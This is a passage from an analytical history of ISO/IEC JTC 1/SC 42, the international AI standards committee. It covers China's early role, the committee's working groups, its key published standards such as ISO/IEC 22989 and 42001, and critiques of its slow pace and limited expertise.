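According to Ding and colleagues, China sent a large delegation. The China Electronic Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, coordinated the group, and CESI's vice president, Sun Wenlong, led it. It included Tencent, Huawei, the facial recognition company SenseTime, the speech recognition company iFlytek, and academics from Peking University and elsewhere.

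The delegation made several technical proposals on the representation of neural networks, model compression (making a trained model smaller so that it needs less memory and computing power) and "knowledge maps". China also got the convenorship of SG 1, though Ding and colleagues name the convenor as Liu Yuli, a CESI official, not Tangli Liu. Chinese media presented the post as a gain in the country's "right to speak" in international bodies. The phrase is common in Chinese policy and means influence over rules and debates.

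The delegation also presented a white paper on AI standardisation that China's national body, SAC, had issued in January. CESI had overseen it, and about 30 companies, universities and research institutes had contributed. Most were Chinese, but the Chinese branches of IBM, Intel and Panasonic also took part.

The white paper sorts standards into five layers, from foundations up to applications, with safety and ethics applying to all of them. It lists 23 standards as urgent. Its appendix lists 200 existing or planned standards related to AI, of which 20 were on their way to adoption by ISO and IEC. Of these, 19 concerned biometrics and one concerned robots, so China had little international work under way on AI in general.

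The white paper set out four ethical principles: human interests, liability, transparency, and "consistency of rights and responsibilities". The last was meant to balance a company's duty to make its systems transparent against its right to protect trade secrets. The paper also acknowledged that existing consent rules did not go far enough to protect privacy, because AI can infer things about people that they never agreed to disclose.

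### Could China shape ethical norms through SC 42?

Ding and colleagues argued that Chinese organisations could influence ethical and social norms as well as technical standards through SC 42, because the committee had a wide scope that was likely to include social issues and China had a strong initial role in it. They feared that policy might then favour government-driven technical organisations and weaken the independent civil society groups that took part in the debate in North America and Europe.

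Both premises need qualification. The analysis, published on 20 June, described the inclusion of social issues as something JTC 1 would urge on the TMB, but the TMB had approved a limited version three weeks earlier. Although China's initial role was substantial, it convened only one of the four groups, and not the one on trustworthiness. A convenor can steer discussion and influence which projects a group proposes, but those projects still need the support of other national bodies, and China has one vote.

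The best later evidence on leadership is in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from a meeting in Versailles that October. The committee thanked 12 convenors, including one from China and two each from Canada and Japan. It also renewed 27 project editorships. Experts from China and the United States held two each, and those from Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom held four each. David Filip, who had convened the trustworthiness study group in Beijing, still led work on that subject and was reappointed until 2027.

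The Chinese editorships were not trivial, however. One was for a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, which is close to the "knowledge maps" that China had proposed in Beijing. The other was for ISO/IEC TS 8200, which SC 42's planned guidance on human oversight of AI extends. The editor of TS 8200 therefore has some influence over how SC 42 describes human control, which is both an ethical and a technical matter.

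SC 42 also records which countries object to a resolution. In Versailles, it approved seven new projects or ballots on new projects, and countries objected to six of them.

| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description framework for machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States |
| De-identification of machine learning data | India | United States |
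| Data profiles for analytics and machine learning | Korea | France |
| Reliability assessment of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

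Nationality alone does not explain the pattern of objections. The British and American objections to the Chinese-edited project could look like resistance to China, especially as seven other countries abstained, more than on any other proposal. But the same two countries also objected together to two of the three Indian proposals. In April, the United States had objected to a Korean-edited project on lightweight AI systems, while a project with one Chinese and one American editor passed without objection, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Some members may have thought that SC 42 was starting too many projects, or that these were poorly prepared.

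China recorded no objections in Versailles. The United Kingdom recorded six, counting those to longer deadlines for existing projects, and the United States recorded four. None of these objections stopped a resolution, so they are better evidence of disagreement than of blocking. The lists also contain only resolutions that passed, so they would omit proposals that failed in a working group and changes that a country's experts had made to a draft.

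Ding and colleagues had also predicted serious disagreement over social and ethical issues. The template for ethical implications drew two objections, but the proposal on generative AI output, which was about data quality, drew four.

So far, the records give little support to the idea that China would dominate SC 42's work on ethics. Quieter influence on the drafts remains possible, but it now has to compete with that of many more participants. By September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 counted 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts.

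The worry about civil society is better supported, although it has less to do with China. ILNAS mentions companies, researchers and standards bodies among the delegates in Beijing, but no consumer or human rights groups. A committee that works through national standards bodies and volunteer experts tends to favour organisations that can pay people to attend, whichever country has the most influence.

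## From the initial programme to published standards, October 2018 to 2026

By the summer of 2018, SC 42 had regained the programme that JTC 1 had wanted for it, but most of the topics still had no projects. SC 42 set up the missing projects at its next three plenaries, in Sunnyvale, California (8 to 12 October 2018), Dublin (8 to 12 April 2019) and Tokyo (7 to 11 October 2019).

### Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo

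In Sunnyvale, SC 42 turned the study groups on trustworthiness and use cases into working groups, WG 3 and WG 4, and kept their convenors, David Filip and Fumihiro Maruyama. It also created WG 2 for the big data projects, under Wo Chang, who had led WG 9. The study group on computational approaches continued for another six months, partly to consider a Canadian proposal on measuring the classification performance of machine learning models. The group became WG 5 in Dublin.

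According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 approved the first four projects of its own at its Sunnyvale meeting. Three were reports on trustworthiness: a general overview, one on bias and one on the robustness of neural networks. The fourth was a collection of use cases. At its Dublin meeting, SC 42 added reports on computational approaches and on ethical and societal concerns.

Societal concerns were the only founding topic that never got a working group. SC 42 decided in Sunnyvale to deal with them through WG 3 and WG 4 "for now", and its 2025 structure still has no separate group. Diab (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the committee saw reliability and privacy as already part of trustworthiness, and AI's effects on employment as going well beyond information technology. It saw algorithmic bias, industrial safety and eavesdropping as somewhere in between. These are almost the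 same three examples that SC 42 had given the TMB, so the committee was keeping roughly to the limits it had proposed.

SC 42 also agreed to a joint project with SC 40 on how organisations should govern their use of AI, provided that SC 42 administered the joint group. JTC 1 accepted these terms in November 2018. A German proposal led to a standard on risk management. In Tokyo, SC 42 approved an Indian proposal on managing big data analytics and set up an advisory group to study whether AI needed a management-system standard.

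### What became of the founding topics

All five topics on JTC 1's original form led to publications, as did use cases, which SC 42 had added in Beijing.

| Topic | First document published by SC 42 | Year | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big data | ISO/IEC 20546, overview and vocabulary | 2019 | International Standard |
| Trustworthiness | ISO/IEC TR 24028, overview | 2020 | Technical report |
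| Use cases | ISO/IEC TR 24030, collection of examples | 2021 | Technical report |
| Computational methods | ISO/IEC TR 24372, overview | 2021 | Technical report |
| Foundational standards | ISO/IEC 23053, machine learning framework, then ISO/IEC 22989, terminology | 2022 | International Standards |
| Societal concerns | ISO/IEC TR 24368, overview | 2022 | Technical report |

The big data standards came first because WG 9 had done much of the drafting. Parts 2 and 5 of its reference architecture, ISO/IEC 20547, were published in early 2018, before the transfer to SC 42. SC 42 published the big data vocabulary in February 2019, four months later than WG 9 had planned. Part 3, the architecture, needed a second round of voting and was published in March 2020. Part 1 followed in August 2020, more than two years late.

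With that series nearly finished, SC 42 widened WG 2's remit in April 2020 from big data to data for AI, big data and analytics. The group then started a series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259. Part 2, published in 2024, defines characteristics of data that an organisation can measure, for example to check whether its records are good enough to train a model. This work fits an AI committee much better than a general architecture for big data did, so the transfer makes more sense now than it did in 2017.

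The trustworthiness overview, TR 24028, covers most of the questions that SC 42 had given its study group in Beijing. TR 24029-1 (2021) gives background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. TR 24027 (2021) deals with bias in AI systems and in decisions made with their help. Its first editor, Jutta Williams of the United States, stepped down, and Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom took over in 2019.

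Both of the narrower reports led to more practical documents. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour instead of relying only on test examples. TS 12791 (2024) describes techniques for reducing unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It is a technical specification, which committees use when a subject is not ready for a full International Standard.

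WG 4's first collection contained more than 130 use cases, and the 2024 edition has over 185. SC 42 asked more than 15 partner organisations to contribute and later added space for ethical information to the use-case template. In WG 5, the 2018 Canadian proposal became TS 4213, a technical specification on classification performance, in 2022.

The report on ethical and societal concerns took the longest of the six that SC 42 approved in Sunnyvale and Dublin. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022*, it gives a high-level overview of principles, processes and methods without advocating any particular set of values. That probably made it easier for dozens of countries to accept, but it gives little help to a developer who has to choose between two conflicting values. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is more useful in practice because it guides organisations through assessing how an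 AI system and its foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society.

### ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053, from proposal to publication

The two foundational standards were meant to define terms for the other groups, but they were published after the first reports on trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. The two standards were the oldest AI projects in the programme. National bodies were already voting on both proposals when JTC 1 met in Vladivostok in October 2017.

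JTC 1 approved the projects, and in April 2018 SC 42 assigned them to WG 1. Wei Wei of Germany became editor of 22989, on concepts and terminology, and Milan Patel of the United Kingdom became editor of 23053, the framework for systems that use machine learning. By October, WG 1 had dealt with the ballot comments and written the first working drafts. The second drafts were due in November, but in January 2019 Diab still listed both projects at the first working draft stage.

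After a year of drafting, 22989 contained five definitions of artificial intelligence. WG 1 replaced them with one new definition in time for the Dublin plenary. The group also wanted to rewrite the material on a system's life cycle, which was too close to the life cycle of ordinary software. In Tokyo, SC 42 asked SC 38, the cloud computing subcommittee, to comment on the next versions.

SC 42's members had approved the committee drafts of ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 by September 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. The drafts then went to the wider vote of national bodies that every International Standard needs. SC 42 published 23053 in June 2022. ISO/IEC had set a deadline of 7 March for 22989 and published it on 19 July.

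ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that works towards objectives people have set and produces, for example, forecasts, decisions, recommendations or "content". It uses "artificial intelligence" only for the discipline of researching and developing such systems.

Unlike the 1995 definition, this one does not depend on what people associate with human intelligence. A spam filter clearly qualifies, because it makes decisions for a purpose that someone has set. A one-line rule that deletes every message containing the word "lottery" seems to qualify too. Under a note to the definition, the system "can" use AI techniques to build a model but does not have to. The definition therefore settles some doubtful cases, but only because it is broad enough to include almost any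 software.

Other entries are stricter. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. A driverless car that takes its passenger to the chosen address is therefore automated, not autonomous, and the standard has a section on "automated vehicles". Test data, used to assess a finished model, must not overlap with the data used to train it. Two entries, on declarative and procedural knowledge, come from the 1995 vocabulary.

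The definitions cover AI in general, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, language processing and computer vision. The rest of the document explains concepts such as a system's life cycle, from inception to retirement, and the roles of those involved, including the provider, the customer and the "AI subject". It also has short sections on societal impact and legal jurisdiction.

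ISO/IEC 23053 has a narrower scope. It provides a framework for describing a generic machine learning system, its components and their functions. A company and its supplier could use it to establish which part of a system each is talking about, but neither standard sets requirements for how well the system has to work.

The work took almost five years. SC 42 first met six months in. Agreeing on a definition took another year, during which WG 1 also drafted the rest of the text. Nearly two more years passed between the committee drafts and publication.

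That last stretch was long even for SC 42. The committee had allowed 19 months from committee draft to publication for its governance project with SC 40, and the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 38507, was published in April 2022, about five months late. From April 2020 the committee also had to hold its plenaries online, and it reported that members were tired of calls. The subject made the work harder, since a vocabulary for the whole field gives every specialist group something to object to. But judging by the dates, procedure seems to have taken more time than the argument over what AI is.

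In 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989 free of charge, and ISO/IEC offers it for download. European standards bodies adopted the standard in June 2023 as EN ISO/IEC 22989.

### A standard that companies can be audited against

Most of the first documents are technical reports, which describe AI or the problems it raises. Not every International Standard contains requirements. ISO/IEC 22989 mainly supplies definitions, and ISO/IEC 38507 gives guidance to company boards.

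ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work with AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. At a company that sells a diagnostic program, for example, the auditor would check how the company identifies and manages the program's risks, but the certificate would not show that the program diagnoses patients correctly.

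The topics JTC 1 listed in 2017 did not include such a standard. The advisory group from Tokyo, led by Jim MacFie of Canada, wrote the study needed to justify one. SC 42 approved the study in April 2020 and a project plan that October. The standard was published a little over three years later. In July 2025, SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that do the audits.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) compares 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security. It reports "widespread attention from industry and governments" but does not give the number of certificates issued. It also describes 42001 as less than a year old, when it was nearly two, so JTC 1 probably copied the passage from an earlier plan.

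### Growth since Beijing

SC 42 has more than three times as many participating members as it had at its first meeting.

| Date | P-members | O-members | Published | Active projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2018 | 15 | 2 | – | – |
| January 2019 | 22 | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| September 2022 | 35 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 |

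The 2020 figures are from ISO, and the later ones are from SC 42's business plans. The 2022 plan also gives a second count, of 33 participants and 17 observers. By April 2026, a catalogue entry for SC 42 showed 45 published standards.

About 250 people now attend a plenary, half of them online, compared with 87 in Beijing. But SC 42 is taking on projects faster than it can finish them. In the year to September 2025, it published eight documents and added 17 projects. At eight a year, it would need more than seven years to complete the 61 projects it already had.

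### Is SC 42 too slow, and does it have the right experts?

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compared three groups of countries that could write safety standards for the most capable AI models. Fort rated the "globally inclusive" group, modelled on SC 42's membership, high on legitimacy but low on expertise and responsiveness. A smaller group, made up of the EU and ten like-minded countries, got the opposite ratings.

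SC 42's record supports the criticism of its pace. It first planned to publish the overview of neural network robustness in August 2019, then in May 2020, and published it in March 2021. In October 2020 it agreed to ballot a project on explaining the outputs of AI systems, and the resulting document came out in September 2025.

The vocabulary shows how such delays can leave a standard out of date. It appeared four months before ChatGPT, and none of its section headings mentions generative AI. Its definition of an AI system does cover chatbots, because it lists "content" as an output. By November 2024, ISO/IEC was preparing a correction or amendment, and in July 2026 the British catalogue listed the ISO/IEC standard as current but under review. Fort notes that committees typically revise a standard every five years but can start sooner.

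The timelines for future work are not much shorter. In 2025, WG 4 expected to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months, although companies were already selling agents. WG 5 listed a "potential AGI related topic" with a timeline of five years or more.

The criticism about expertise is harder to judge. Fort rated a group of countries, but a country with few AI specialists can vote on a draft without helping to write it. The editors come mostly from countries with large technology sectors. SC 42 lists their nationality but not their employers or qualifications, so it is unclear how many have worked on the most advanced models. Such experience matters less for writing a vocabulary than for designing a test of dangerous capabilities, which few people outside the leading companies and specialised institutes know how to do.

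SC 42 argues that new members bring different requirements and solutions, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations. The standards are meant for every industry and region, so the committee needs to know what their users require. This is a good case for broad participation in standards on terminology or management. Fort sees a narrower role for SC 42's model. The paper suggests that the three groups could work in parallel, with the inclusive one best suited to standards that need the widest participation, such as those for interfaces and networking. It assigns process and management standards, which would include ISO/IEC 42001, to the other two.

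Fort also found that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, had played a "fairly limited" part in standards work by August 2024, and argued that they could supply some of the missing expertise. As of June 2026, ISO's list of organisations in liaison with SC 42 still included no safety institute, but the list would not show an institute that took part through its national body.

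The same list shows that the IEEE has returned and that MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has joined. It also includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, so civil society has more of a place than it did in Beijing. Liaison organisations can contribute to the work but have no vote.

SC 42 has also tried to work more efficiently. It now trains its editors, has a group on best practice for new proposals, and asks its working groups to plan ahead every year. Its newer projects include documents on reporting AI incidents and addressing the risks of generative AI, and a series on testing AI systems. Fort thought more standards were needed in several areas, including testing, but SC 42 estimated that its document on testing systems that continue to learn after deployment was at least five years away.
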